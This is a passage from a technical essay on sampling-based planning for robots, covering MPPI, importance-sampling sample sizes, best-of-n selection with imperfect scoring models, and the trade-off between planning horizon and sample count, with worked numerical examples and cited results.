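A planner can do something like training by keeping its partial successes. Suppose it redraws one of the humanoid's 63 numbers until that number lands in its better half, holding the other 62 fixed, and then moves on to the next. Each number takes two draws on average, so the whole plan takes 126. If the planner instead had to redraw all 63 numbers together until every one landed in its better half, it would need 2⁶³ draws on average.

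The saving relies on the numbers not affecting each other. A knee torque that keeps the humanoid up with one hip angle may topple it with another, so choosing the knee torque first can waste the effort. Wentworth concedes that real skills are correlated, but argues that the exponential still holds unless the correlation rises quickly as the list of requirements grows. A planner can also get around the ceiling by not insisting on every requirement. If it adds up costs, it accepts a plan with 38 good numbers and 25 bad ones when the total is low, whereas Wentworth's recruiter would reject that plan.

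Training also needs feedback. Wentworth observes that any institution able to test whether training works could use the same test to select, and that selecting is often less trouble when the institution needs only a few bits. In simulation the test is easy to run, and many planners combine selection with training. They select from one batch of candidates, move the proposal distribution towards the selected ones, and draw again.

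### Imitating a better distribution

A planner that keeps only its best candidate needs just one good one, but a planner that averages its candidates, as MPPI does, needs enough good ones to represent a whole distribution of good plans. This averaging is a form of importance sampling, which estimates the average of a quantity over a target distribution ν when we can only sample from another distribution μ. It gives each sample a weight ρ, which is how many times more likely the sample is under ν than under μ. If the two distributions differ a lot, nearly all the samples have negligible weight, and the estimate depends on the few that happen to have large weights.

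Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of draws needed is about e^L, where L is the KL divergence D(ν‖μ) in nats. The divergence is the average of ln ρ under the target, so a typical target plan is roughly e^L times likelier under ν than under μ, and it takes about that many draws from μ to see plans of that kind in the right proportion. More precisely, if n = e^(L+t), the average error is at most

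‖f‖ × (e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(ln ρ > L + t/2))

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of the quantity under the target, and the probability is also taken under the target. With n = e^(L−t) draws, the average weight, which ought to be 1, will usually fall well short of it. If ln ρ varies little around its mean, estimates go from useless to reliable within a narrow range of ln n. A second theorem establishes the same threshold for estimates that divide by the total weight, as MPPI does.

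The 1/p rule is the special case in which the target is the proposal distribution restricted to the best fraction p of plans. Each of those plans then has weight 1/p, so the divergence L is ln(1/p) and e^L is exactly 1/p.

A softer target is cheaper. Suppose the target puts each of the humanoid's 63 numbers in its better half with probability 0.9 instead of certainty. (This is MPPI's ideal distribution if the cost is the count of numbers in their worse half and the temperature λ is about 0.46.) Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula for binomial distributions gives

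L = 63 × (0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5)) ≈ 23.2 nats

or 33 bits, so the planner needs around 12 billion samples. Relaxing the demand on each number from 100% to 90% has saved 30 bits, but 12 billion is still far out of reach. The figure is only rough, because ln ρ has a standard deviation of about 5 nats here, which blurs the threshold by a factor of nearly 200 in either direction. The older method of calculating sample sizes from the variance of the estimate would call for 34 trillion. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that variance often demands far more samples than good performance requires.

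Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replaced the approximate threshold with an exact condition: the estimate converges if and only if n outgrows the weight ρ of a random draw from the target. They also derived an identity that connects imitation with hitting a region. Let every target plan lie in a region A, and let the proposal land in A with probability q. Then

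D(ν‖μ) = ln(1/q) + D(ν‖μ restricted to A)

The first term is the optimization needed to reach the region, and the second is the extra optimization needed to match how the target weights the plans inside it. A planner that accepts any plan in A needs only the first. Since the second term can't be negative, q is at least e^(−D), so a proposal with a small divergence from the target must cover the region reasonably well.

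### What averaging costs

MPPI's weighted average can go wrong for two reasons, and Lei and colleagues bound each of them. With unlimited candidates, MPPI returns the mean of its ideal distribution, which weights each plan by exp(−J/λ). At any temperature above zero this mean generally differs from the best plan. If a single best plan stands clear of its rivals, the distance between the two is at most

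R + (2 u_max √(mH) / p(r)) × e^(−g/λ)

Here m is the number of motors, H the horizon and u_max the largest allowed motor setting. The coverage term p(r) is the probability that a random candidate lands within distance r of the best plan. R is any distance greater than r, and g is roughly the extra cost of plans farther than R from the best one, minus an allowance for how much the cost can vary within r of it. If p(r) is zero, the bound is infinite. Otherwise a lower temperature λ can make up for poor coverage, because g/λ has to rise by only ln(1/p(r)) to cancel a factor of 1/p(r).

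The low temperature then makes the second error worse, which comes from using a finite number of candidates. With M candidates (Lei and colleagues' symbol for the sample count), the distance between the actual average and the unlimited-sample one is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

4 u_max √(mH/(Mδ)) × e^(Γ/2)

Γ measures the mismatch between the ideal distribution and the proposal. It is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is never smaller than the KL divergence. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives both a sufficient and a necessary sample size in terms of Γ. In the worst case Γ grows as 1/λ², so halving the temperature λ can quadruple it.

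The error falls as M^(−1/2), which makes each halving cost two bits. On the face of it dimension matters little, since it enters only through √(mH), about 8 for 63 numbers. But when the numbers are independent, their contributions to Γ add up. In the 90% example Γ is 31.2 nats and the factor e^(Γ/2) is nearly 6 million, so the planner needs about 34 trillion candidates just to cancel it. (This is the variance-based figure again, and the real requirement may be lower.)

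Lei and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated four-link arm that had to reach through a narrow passage. Each plan consisted of five steps of four torques, or 20 numbers. They compared two proposal distributions of the same width, one centred on a near-optimal plan computed in advance and the other on zero torque. They fixed the temperature at 7, varied the sample count M from 500 to 50,000, and ran each setting 24 times. They measured the error as the distance from a reference average over 400,000 samples. The error fell approximately as M^(−1/2) for both proposals, so a hundred times as many candidates, or 6.6 more bits, cut it about tenfold. The proposal centred on the near-optimal plan had the smaller error at every sample count.

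That result is about how accurately MPPI computes its own average. Each proposal had its own reference, and more samples brought the planner closer to that reference whether or not the reference was a good plan. In a separate test of the unlimited-sample average, the well-centred proposal also generally came closer to the best plan. More samples reduce the sampling noise, but they don't correct an error in the average that comes from the proposal.

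Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, reached a similar bound by another route, and theirs shows the role of coverage more plainly. The probability that one MPPI update with N candidates misses the unlimited-sample result by more than t is at most

(4/(Nζ)) × (1 + V/t²)

where V measures the spread of the weighted candidates and ζ is the average of exp(−(J − J_best)/λ) over the proposal distribution. This ζ is a soft version of p: a candidate as good as the best plan counts as 1, and a worse one counts as a fraction. The number of candidates has to be well above 1/ζ before the bound guarantees anything.

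Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, proved that for smooth costs without constraints, the error in MPPI's plan shrinks with the square of the proposal's noise width, and the plan's excess cost with the fourth power, provided that the temperature falls in step. Halving the width would then cut the excess cost to about a sixteenth. But this result assumes unlimited samples. With a finite number, narrow noise around a bad plan will probably produce no good candidates, so their algorithm starts with wide noise and narrows it as it re-centres on better plans.

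### Planners with more candidates

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, ran an experiment that comes close to the assumption of a correct score. They tested Cosmos Policy, a model that generates a robot's next actions along with images of the expected result, on 24 household tasks in the simulator RoboCasa. They ran each of 720 task-and-scene pairs 16 times with different random seeds and counted a pair as solved if any of the first K runs succeeded, as a perfect judge of outcomes would. For K = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the share solved was 64.3%, 68.3%, 71.4%, 74.7% and 77.4%. The four doublings added 4.0, 3.1, 3.3 and 2.7 percentage points, so the share rose almost linearly with log K.

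If every scene had the same 64.3% chance of success, two independent runs would have solved 87% of scenes and four would have solved 98%. Coverage grew more slowly than that because the scenes' chances of success varied so much. Going from K runs to 2K mostly adds scenes that a single run solves with probability between about 1/(2K) and 1/K, so a steady gain per doubling suggests that similar numbers of scenes fall into each of these ranges. Individual tasks didn't follow the average. Coverage for setting up a coffee mug rose from 20% to 63.3%, while coverage for moving an object from the counter to the cabinet stayed at 63.3% throughout.

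These were complete runs, each with many rounds of planning. To isolate a single choice, Yuan and colleagues also restored the simulator to 48 recorded states, executed each of 16 candidates from each one and let the same policy finish the task. A random choice succeeded in about 69% of states, a perfect choice among the first four candidates in 72.9%, and a perfect choice among all 16 in 79.2%. This is again about three points per doubling, but the improvement from four to 16 candidates comes from only three states. In 42 of the 48 states, all 16 candidates led to the same outcome, so selection could not change the result.

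Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, varied the candidates within a round. Their planner adjusts the footsteps of a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, so that it doesn't tread on or bump into things in a cluttered space. The results for MPPI, averaged over ten random seeds, were these:

| Sample count | Deviation from intended footsteps | Planned violations | Actual violations | Planning time (ms) |
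|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.046 | 32.9 | 42.5 | 111 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 15.7 | 30.9 | 143 |
| 512 | 0.024 | 8.4 | 34.1 | 171 |

Shirwatkar and colleagues report diminishing returns beyond 256 candidates. Returns did diminish per candidate, since going from 32 to 256 candidates removed about 17 planned violations and adding another 256 removed about 7, but they did not diminish per bit, or doubling of the sample count. The three doublings from 32 to 256 removed an average of 5.7 planned violations each, and the doubling from 256 to 512 removed 7.3. Deviation from the intended footsteps also fell more in the last doubling than in the earlier ones on average. Three sample counts can't establish a curve, but these show no sign of the slowdown that a bell curve would produce. Actual violations stopped falling at 256, which depends on how well the plans predict the robot's movements and how quickly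 they reach the robot.

The largest improvements came from a search that isn't one-shot. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested planners that use the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of plans, keeps the best few, fits a new bell curve to them and draws again. The small search scored 320 plans in 5 rounds of 64, and the large one 9000 in 30 rounds of 300. For the learned world model JEPA-WM, following a single plan to the end gave these success rates over 144 trials:

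| Task | 320 plans | 9000 plans | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into place) | 12.5% | 67.4% | 11.4 points |
| Wall (reaching the next room through a door) | 27.1% | 73.6% | 9.7 points |
| PointMaze (steering a ball through a maze) | 61.8% | 77.1% | 3.2 points |

Two search sizes per task are too few to tell whether success follows log n. On Push-T, the last batch contained a successful plan in 26.4% of trials with the small search and 68.8% with the large one. On PointMaze, the share was already 90.3% with the small search and hardly changed with the large one, and the gain per doubling was much smaller than on Push-T.

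Much of the effect on Push-T came from moving the proposal. A random plan from the small search's last batch succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for one from the large search's last batch. A one-shot search from a fixed proposal can't change the quality of a random candidate, so moving the proposal is much closer to Wentworth's training than to selection. According to *LeWorldModel* (2026), which also uses 30 rounds of 300, the method gets harder to apply as the action space grows, and it may settle on a plan that is only locally best.

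### Better proposals in place of more candidates

A proposal that puts more of its plans in the target region should need fewer candidates, and we can measure the reduction in bits. *Toward Single-Step MPPI via Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) compares planners with and without a learned proposal on a simulated walking task for a four-legged robot. Ordinary MPPI with 16,384 samples reached the goal in 83 of 100 runs. A version with a learned proposal reached it in all 100 with 512 samples, 32 times fewer, or five bits less selection per round. A learned controller on its own succeeded in 95 runs, so most of the advantage was available before the planner compared any candidates.

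A planner's success also depends on the space from which it draws candidates. In *Skill-JEPA* (2026), choosing among learned skills instead of raw actions raised the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of task and planner, with the number of model evaluations fixed at 9000 per round. Plain best-of-n competes well with search that refines its draws when the initial draws are already good. Predictive Sampling, which doesn't refine its initial draws, was among the best planners on three of the four tasks at the longest distance, with success rates of 76% to 94%.

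Extra computing power can also be used to test each plan more thoroughly instead of comparing more plans. Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Do My Samples Help?*, built a planner for a robot arm that can simulate about 14,000 rollouts ten times a second in a pushing task. It can use each rollout for a different plan, or try each plan under several guesses about the object's position or friction and average the costs. With ten guesses per plan, it compares 1,400 plans, which is 3.3 bits less selection. If costs follow a bell curve, this reduces the best plan's expected advantage over the average plan by about 0.6 standard deviations, from 3.9. In their experiments, the best split depended on the task. When the robot pushed a block that its camera often lost sight of, scoring each plan under several possible block positions could improve the results, despite the smaller number of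 plans.

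## What are the bits worth when the score is wrong?

Comparing a tenth as many plans could help Dierking and colleagues' robot because log₂ n measures only how hard a planner selects plans by its score. How much that selection helps depends on how closely the score tracks the true result.

### The discount for an imperfect score

Let S be a candidate's gain in score, meaning how far its predicted cost falls below the average, and let V be its true gain, meaning how far the cost it would really incur falls below the average. Measure each in its own standard deviations. If S and V jointly follow a bell curve with correlation r, then

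V = rS + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is another bell-curve variable, independent of S. The planner chooses by S alone, so the winner's Z averages zero, and the winner's true gain is on average r times its gain in score.

The best of 1000 candidates gains 3.24 standard deviations in score. If the score's correlation with true value is r = 0.5, the true gain is half that, 1.62 standard deviations. A planner with a perfect score would get the same gain from about 12 candidates, so roughly ten bits of selection with the imperfect score are worth about 3.6 bits with a perfect one.

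| Correlation r | True gain from 1000 candidates | Candidates needed with a perfect score | Equivalent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 1000 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | about 340 | 8.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | about 53 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | about 12 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 1.6 |

For large n, the gain in score is close to √(2 ln n). If choosing among m candidates with an error-free score would do equally well, then r√(2 ln n) = √(2 ln m), so ln m = r² ln n. The useful bits are therefore about r² log₂ n, or a quarter of the total at r = 0.5. The useful share falls slowly toward this limit. At r = 0.5, it is still 36% for a thousand candidates and about 32% for a million (6.3 bits out of 20).

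If the score is the true gain plus an independent error, the factor r² is also the share of the score's variance that comes from real differences between plans. At r = 0.5, the error has three times the variance of the true gain. The best of 1000 plans then scores 6.48 standard deviations of the true gain above average, but its true gain is only 1.62 standard deviations above average. The other three quarters of the predicted advantage is error, and this overestimate is known as the optimizer's curse.

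Only errors that differ between candidates affect which one is chosen, because an error shared by all of them shifts every cost equally (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Search or Scoring?*). In one of that paper's sets of candidate plans, about half of the squared prediction error was shared in this way. A model's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to r. A warm start can raise or lower r, because similar candidates share more of their error but also differ less in true cost.

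Selection can work even when the error depends on the true gain. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that when both follow bell curves, pushing up the score keeps improving the true gain whenever the error has less variance than the gain, however the two are correlated. Under that condition, r must be positive. If the error has more variance than the gain and tends to favour bad plans, r can be negative, and every doubling of n then makes the result worse.

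### When more candidates do harm

With bell curves and a positive r, extra candidates never hurt on average. To see what can go wrong otherwise, let Q(u) be the average true value of plans at quantile u of the score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, combine it with the winner's density from earlier to get the average true value of the best of n:

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

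As n grows, the weight moves towards u = 1, so the result can decline only if Q decreases over some range of u, where plans with better scores are actually worse.

Gui and colleagues work out when this happens if true values are bounded and the error is independent of them. With Gaussian errors, a very high score remains good evidence of a good plan, and the winner's value rises towards the best possible. With exponential tails (the Laplace distribution), it levels off below that. With power-law tails, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, and the winner's value returns to that of a random plan. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar result for a selector that accepts anything scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the true value of what it accepts returns to the average if the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed.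 If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper bound, it grows without limit.

Gaussian errors can also do harm if their size depends on the plan. When the errors are largest on the worst plans, selecting from enough candidates will give a worse result than choosing at random, because the bad plans' scores vary the most and one of them eventually gets the highest score. This could plausibly happen with a learned model that has seen mostly competent movement. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations where more candidates did harm, the score still ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

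Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the turn comes when each candidate either succeeds or fails. Let successes have scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and failures a lower mean μ₂ and a larger standard deviation σ₂. The best failure catches up with the best success at roughly

n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

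If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, n* is about 3000. Raising the larger standard deviation to 1.4 lowers n* to 23.

Even a rare error in the model can make the planner choose a bad plan. Suppose the score is perfect except on one proposal in a thousand, where the model predicts a gain of 10 standard deviations but the robot actually loses 10. The planner picks such a proposal whenever one is among its samples.

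| Sample count n | Chance of picking a flawed plan | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.42 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1000 | 63% | −5.13 |

Score and true gain still correlate at 0.82 over all proposals, so the correlation doesn't reveal the problem. A trial with ten candidates would probably miss it too. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores is almost undetectable until n approaches 1/δ.

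Planners do produce such plans in practice. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) calls planning "effectively an adversarial attack" on the planner's own model. In its example, a planner for a chemical reactor produced abrupt valve settings, and the predicted behaviour differed widely from the real behaviour. But harm at practical sample counts is far from universal. Gui and colleagues examined learned scoring models on several kinds of language task and found that declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

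### More candidates from the same source

Jia and colleagues tested the effect on robot planners. For each of 168 tasks in Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation problems, they took 30 action sequences from demonstrations and executed every one. They then drew random subsets of different sizes from these sequences and used a learned world model, DINO-WM, to select the sequence with the lowest predicted cost in each subset.

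A single random sequence solved 45% of tasks. In 95% of tasks, at least one of the 30 sequences succeeded, and choosing among them by applying the same cost function to the *real* outcomes solved 80%. Choosing by the model's predictions solved at most 54%, with between 5 and 12 candidates, and 50% with all 30, a gain over one candidate that was too small to distinguish from chance. As the number of candidates grew, the predicted cost of the chosen sequence fell from 0.80 to 0.53, but its real cost fell only from 0.65 to 0.51, so about half of the predicted improvement was real.

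The average combines opposite trends. In the third of tasks where the model ranked the sequences most accurately, going from one candidate to 30 raised success from 47% to 63%. In the third where it ranked them least accurately, success fell from 42% to 32%. On Push-T, 73% of tasks had at least one successful candidate among the 900, and the model's choice solved 69%. Better scoring could therefore have added little there, and larger gains would have required better candidates.

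These were single plans carried out to the end. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar limit when a learned policy proposed the candidates and a world model chose among them, with success peaking at sixteen candidates.

### Bounds on the damage

Two recent analyses bound the loss from best-of-n under an imperfect score without assuming bell curves. Both concern language models. In Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, the n answers are independent draws, and true rewards lie between 0 and R. The scoring model's mean squared error over random answers is ε². A coverage number C describes how hard it is to draw answers like those of a better comparison policy: it is the average, over that policy's answers, of how many times likelier each one is there than under the proposal distribution. Once n is large enough relative to C, the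 shortfall from the comparison policy is at most a constant times

R C ln(R/ε)/n + √(nε²)

The first term falls with n because good answers are more likely to appear. The second follows from the n-fold limit on selection, which caps the mean squared error on the chosen answer at nε² and the average size of that error at √(nε²). One more bit of selection can therefore multiply this part of the loss by √2.

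The sum is smallest when n is proportional to (RC ln(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3). If we ignore the logarithm, cutting the model's error to an eighth makes the best n four times as large, which adds two bits.

Huang and colleagues also prove that for some problems the loss really does grow as fast as the second term. For example, if the model overrates a fraction 1/n of answers by ε√n and scores the rest correctly, its mean squared error is only ε², but an overrated answer appears among the n candidates about 63% of the time. They propose a sampler that gives high scores less extreme weight, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

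Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, obtain a bound that stays finite as n grows, by assuming more about the errors. They replace both the score and the true reward with quantiles between 0 and 1, and let e be the *largest* difference between the two for any answer. The shortfall from the best possible answer is then at most

e(√C₁ + √C₂) + √(2 ln(1 + (C₁ − 1)/n))

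where 1/C₁ is the probability of drawing a top-scored answer and 1/C₂ that of drawing a truly best one. More candidates shrink the second term to zero and leave the first unchanged. The first can be large, though. If each kind of answer turns up once in 10,000 draws, it equals 200e, and since no shortfall can exceed 1, the bound is informative only if the model places every answer within half a percentile of its true rank.

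In Aminian and colleagues' experiment, a small language model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. With a weak scoring model, large sample counts made the chosen answers more harmful. Picking an answer at random with weights exp(β × score) reduced this effect. That rule also selects less strongly. With ten candidates and β = 1, its KL divergence is at most 1.21 bits.

Much of Huang and colleagues' argument carries over to one round of planning. They treat an answer as a sequence of tokens, and a plan is similarly a sequence of actions. The √(nε²) argument needs only the n-fold limit, which holds even when the old plan is among the candidates, provided ε² is the error on the reference planner's choices. Aminian and colleagues' bound transfers less well because it assumes a finite set of answers. With continuous motor settings, the probability of drawing the single best plan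 is zero, which makes the bound infinite.

Neither result covers the control loop. A language model returns the whole answer it selected, but a controller carries out only the beginning of a plan, so the true value of its choice also depends on the plans chosen in later rounds. The robot's earlier actions also determine the states in which the planner must predict, whereas a language model's prompts come from outside. The robot may therefore reach states where ε is much larger than in testing. With a warm start, the proposal distribution also depends on a plan that the same model has already rated highly, perhaps by mistake.

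### What repetition corrects

Starting each round from the measured state can keep prediction errors from accumulating, as *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) notes for its own best-of-n planner. Zhang and Li found that re-planning raised success in every comparison with the same search size per plan. But some of that benefit came from the extra search. On Push-T, a single plan given as much search as all the re-planning rounds combined succeeded in 70 of 144 trials, compared with 52 for re-planning.

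But each round still scores its candidates with the same model. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) measured the error that remained in a Push-T controller that re-planned after every action with 256 candidates. The model predicted an average of 10.9 pixels of progress for the chosen plans, which would actually have achieved 1.2. Pandya then replaced the learned scores with exact ones from the simulator, keeping the learned proposals and the rate of re-planning. The block's best overlap with its target rose by 12.2 percentage points on average and improved in all 15 training runs.

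A wrong model can do the same damage as a wrong cost function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would also reverse it under a perfect model. Re-planning protects even less against a wrong cost function, because measuring the state cannot reveal that the designer left something out.

*LePlanner* (2026) reports a case in which re-planning lowered the success rate. Its original objective scored a plan by the state it reached at a fixed final step. Over 50 Push-T episodes, executing the whole plan succeeded 88% of the time, while re-planning after each of its five blocks of actions succeeded only 52% of the time. In a separate test that used the true state instead of the world model's predictions, the rates were 90% and 43.3%. This ruled out prediction error as the cause and led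 the paper to change its objective.

Over many rounds, it matters whether the errors are independent or shared. Take r = 0.5 and n = 1000 again, with fresh errors and equally varied candidates in every round. One round gains 1.62 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.88. If gains add, a hundred rounds gain 162, give or take 9. The random variation largely averages out, but the discount remains because every round favours candidates whose errors make them look good.

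A shared flaw in the score biases the choice of plan in the same direction every time. Suppose the humanoid's candidate plans vary in two independent traits, each with a standard deviation of 1: how well they keep it upright, A, and how hard they drive its motors, B. The cost function scores a plan as A + B, but hard driving overheats the motors, so the plan's true value is A − 2B. Choosing the best of ten raises the score by 1.54 standard deviations, and so raises each trait by 1.54/√2 ≈ 1.09. After a hundred such rounds, better balance has added 109 and overheating has subtracted 218, for a net loss of 109. If B were only a random scoring error with no effect on the robot, the net result would be a gain of 109. The count ceiling is 332 bits in both cases.

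## How much of a plan's selection reaches the action that is carried out?

Keeping the best of ten candidates produces a KL divergence of 2.02 bits, measured over whole plans, but the machine usually executes only the plan's first action. The divergence for that action alone may be anywhere from zero to the full 2.02 bits, depending on how much the action contributes to the differences in score.

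### Processing cannot add bits

The *data-processing inequality* sets the upper limit. Putting two distributions through the same process never increases the KL divergence between them. Keeping only a plan's first action is such a process, so the first action carries at most as many bits of selection as the whole plan.

In the earlier example of a drone passing a bar, selection by score shifted the distribution over the four routes by 0.75 bits. Suppose the drone's first command is to climb if it is going over the bar, dive if it is going under, and brake if it is going around either side. The first command then doesn't distinguish left from right, so the divergence falls to 0.71 bits. If all four routes began with the same command, the divergence would be zero.

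The proof takes two lines. The probability of a plan is the probability of its first action times the probability of the rest given that action. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so

D(whole plan) = D(first action) + average D(rest of plan, given the first action)

The last term is a KL divergence and can't be negative, which proves the inequality. It also equals the missing bits, which come from selecting among plans that begin with the same action.

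The argument also covers noisy processes. Let X be the action the planner sends and Y the resulting movement. If the robot responds to a given action in the same way whichever planner sent it, Y adds nothing to the divergence once X is known, and D(X) = D(X and Y together) = D(Y) + average D(X, given Y). The last term can't be negative, so noise from loose gears or gusts of wind can leave the movement with fewer bits of divergence than the command, but not more.

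### A plan of 25 actions

Suppose a plan has H = 25 actions and its score is the sum of one contribution from each action, with higher scores being better. In a random plan the contributions are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The total then has a standard deviation of √25 = 5. The best of ten plans averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 7.7 points. All the actions have the same distribution of contributions, so each contributes 7.7/25 ≈ 0.31 points on average.

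To find the first action's bits, write its contribution as

X = G/5 + √(24/25) Z

where G is the plan's total in standard deviations and Z is an independent bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Selection changes only G. For the winner, G has mean 1.54 and variance 0.34, so X has mean m ≈ 0.31 and variance v ≈ 0.97 and still very nearly follows a bell curve. The divergence of such a curve from the original one is (m² + v − 1 − ln v)/2 nats, which comes to 0.048 nats, or 0.07 bits.

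Measured separately, the bits for the 25 actions add up to about 1.7 of the plan's 2.02. The other 0.3 bits come from the dependence between actions. If the winning plan's first action was weak, its later ones were probably strong.

Three ways of using ten candidates per choice give very different results over 25 steps:

| Method | Simulated plans | Model evaluations | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
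| Plan 25 actions once and execute them all | 10 | 250 | 7.7 |
| Plan 25 actions afresh at every step, execute the first | 250 | 6250 | 7.7 |
| Plan one action at every step and execute it | 250 | 250 | 38 |

The second planner gains 0.31 points at each of 25 steps, or about 7.7 points in total, the same as the first planner gains from a single round. At each step, it selects a plan based on all 25 actions but carries out only the first. If it had compared all 250 plans in one round and carried out the whole winning plan, it would have gained about 14 points. The third planner gains 1.54 points at every step because its choice depends only on the next action. Its total gain is √25 = 5 times that of each of the other two.

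The example shows only what is lost by selecting a long plan and carrying out a small part of it. It isn't an argument against re-planning or long horizons, because it leaves out the reasons for both. Its world is deterministic, so a new measurement never reveals anything the plan didn't already allow for. Each action is also rewarded separately, so looking ahead gains nothing.

More of a plan's selection reaches the first action when early actions matter more than late ones. For example, if a cart coasts without friction and a plan of 25 random pushes is scored by the cart's final position, the first push affects the speed for the whole run. That push carries about 0.20 bits of the selection and accounts for 11.5% of the variance in score, compared with 4% when all actions count equally.

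Splines also increase the share of the selection that reaches the action carried out, because one spline point sets many actions. If the humanoid's three spline points contributed equally to the score and the first command depended only on the first point, about 0.59 of the 2.02 bits of selection from ten independent candidates would reach that command.

### When the payoff comes later

Suppose a drone at a closed door has three possible actions. Waiting scores 0 points, pressing a button that opens the door scores −1, and flying forward scores 10 if the door is open and 0 otherwise. The planner draws each action with probability 1/3 and breaks ties at random.

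With a horizon of one action, pressing the button ranks worst. The best-of-ten planner presses it only if all ten candidates are presses, which happens about once in 59,000 rounds. A planner choosing at random would press it a third of the time, so selection does harm here, and adding candidates increases the harm.

With a horizon of two, one plan in nine is "press, then fly forward", which scores nine points. In 69% of rounds, at least one of ten candidates is that plan, and the planner then presses the button.

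The one-step planner's action nevertheless carries more bits than the two-step planner's first action, 0.58 against 0.39, because selection has almost eliminated one of three equally likely actions. A higher number of bits per executed action is therefore no reason to prefer a short horizon when the score leaves out what happens afterwards.

Howell and colleagues call this short-sightedness the core limitation of predictive control, though they note that controllers can often solve tasks much longer than the horizon. One of their remedies is to end each rollout with a value function, a learned estimate of the score from later steps. If that estimate added ten points for an open door, the one-step planner would press the button whenever a press was among its candidates.

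*Soft MPCritic* (2026) combines MPPI with a value function of this kind. Shortening its horizon from 20 steps slowed learning, but a controller with a horizon of 5 still performed well after two million time steps of training.

*Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) considers linear systems with quadratic costs. If the right value function is used as the cost on the final state, the exact optimal plan begins with the same action for every horizon of one step or more. The guarantee for a planner with finitely many samples still generally depends on the horizon, because a longer plan has more numbers to sample.

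### Horizon length against sample count

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* points out that sample count and horizon share one computing budget, along with the number of times the planner re-centres its proposals in a round. In the additive example, a budget of 250 model evaluations per round gives these results:

| Horizon H | Sample count n | Gain in first action | Bits in first action |
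|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 2.82 | 6.53 |
| 5 | 50 | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Lengthening the horizon reduces the number of candidates and spreads the selection over more actions. The second effect is much larger. With 250 candidates instead of ten, the 25-step planner's first action would still gain only 0.56 points.

Extra candidates can't make up for this at any practical cost. For the first action to gain g points, the winning plan must be g√H standard deviations above average. The earlier bound on the best of n, √(2 ln n), then requires

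n ≥ exp(g²H/2)

so the number of bits has to grow in proportion to the horizon. To give the first of 25 actions the 1.54 points that the one-step planner gets from ten candidates, a planner would need more than seven trillion.

*World-Value-Action Model* (2026) proves a related result for plans drawn uniformly from a bounded space. If the feasible paths form a set of much lower dimension than that space, the share of draws that land near a feasible path shrinks exponentially with the horizon. Each additional step then adds a roughly constant number of bits to the selection needed to find such a draw.

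When the planning horizon is very short, lengthening it can reduce error more than drawing more samples. *Safe Learning-based Gradient-free Model Predictive Control Based on Cross-entropy Method* (2021) tested both changes, starting from a horizon of 0.2 seconds and 100 samples. Tripling the sample count to 300 reduced the tracking error only from 1.81 to 1.71 metres. Doubling the horizon to 0.4 seconds with 100 samples reduced it to 1.17 metres, but took longer to compute than tripling the samples. Extending the horizon further to 0.6 seconds helped much less.

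Tahori, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Laguerre-MPPI*, found that a planning horizon can also be too long. They used MPPI with 1000 samples to move a simulated mass to a target and varied the horizon from 5 to 35 steps. Control improved as the horizon increased to 20 steps. Beyond that, it became substantially worse, and results varied more between random seeds.

Their own planner used the same horizons and sample count, but built every plan from five fixed curves and sampled only the five coefficients. It got only slightly worse beyond 20 steps, so most of the damage from a long horizon came from having more numbers to sample rather than from the length itself. However, the curves also smooth the commands, which may account for some of the difference.

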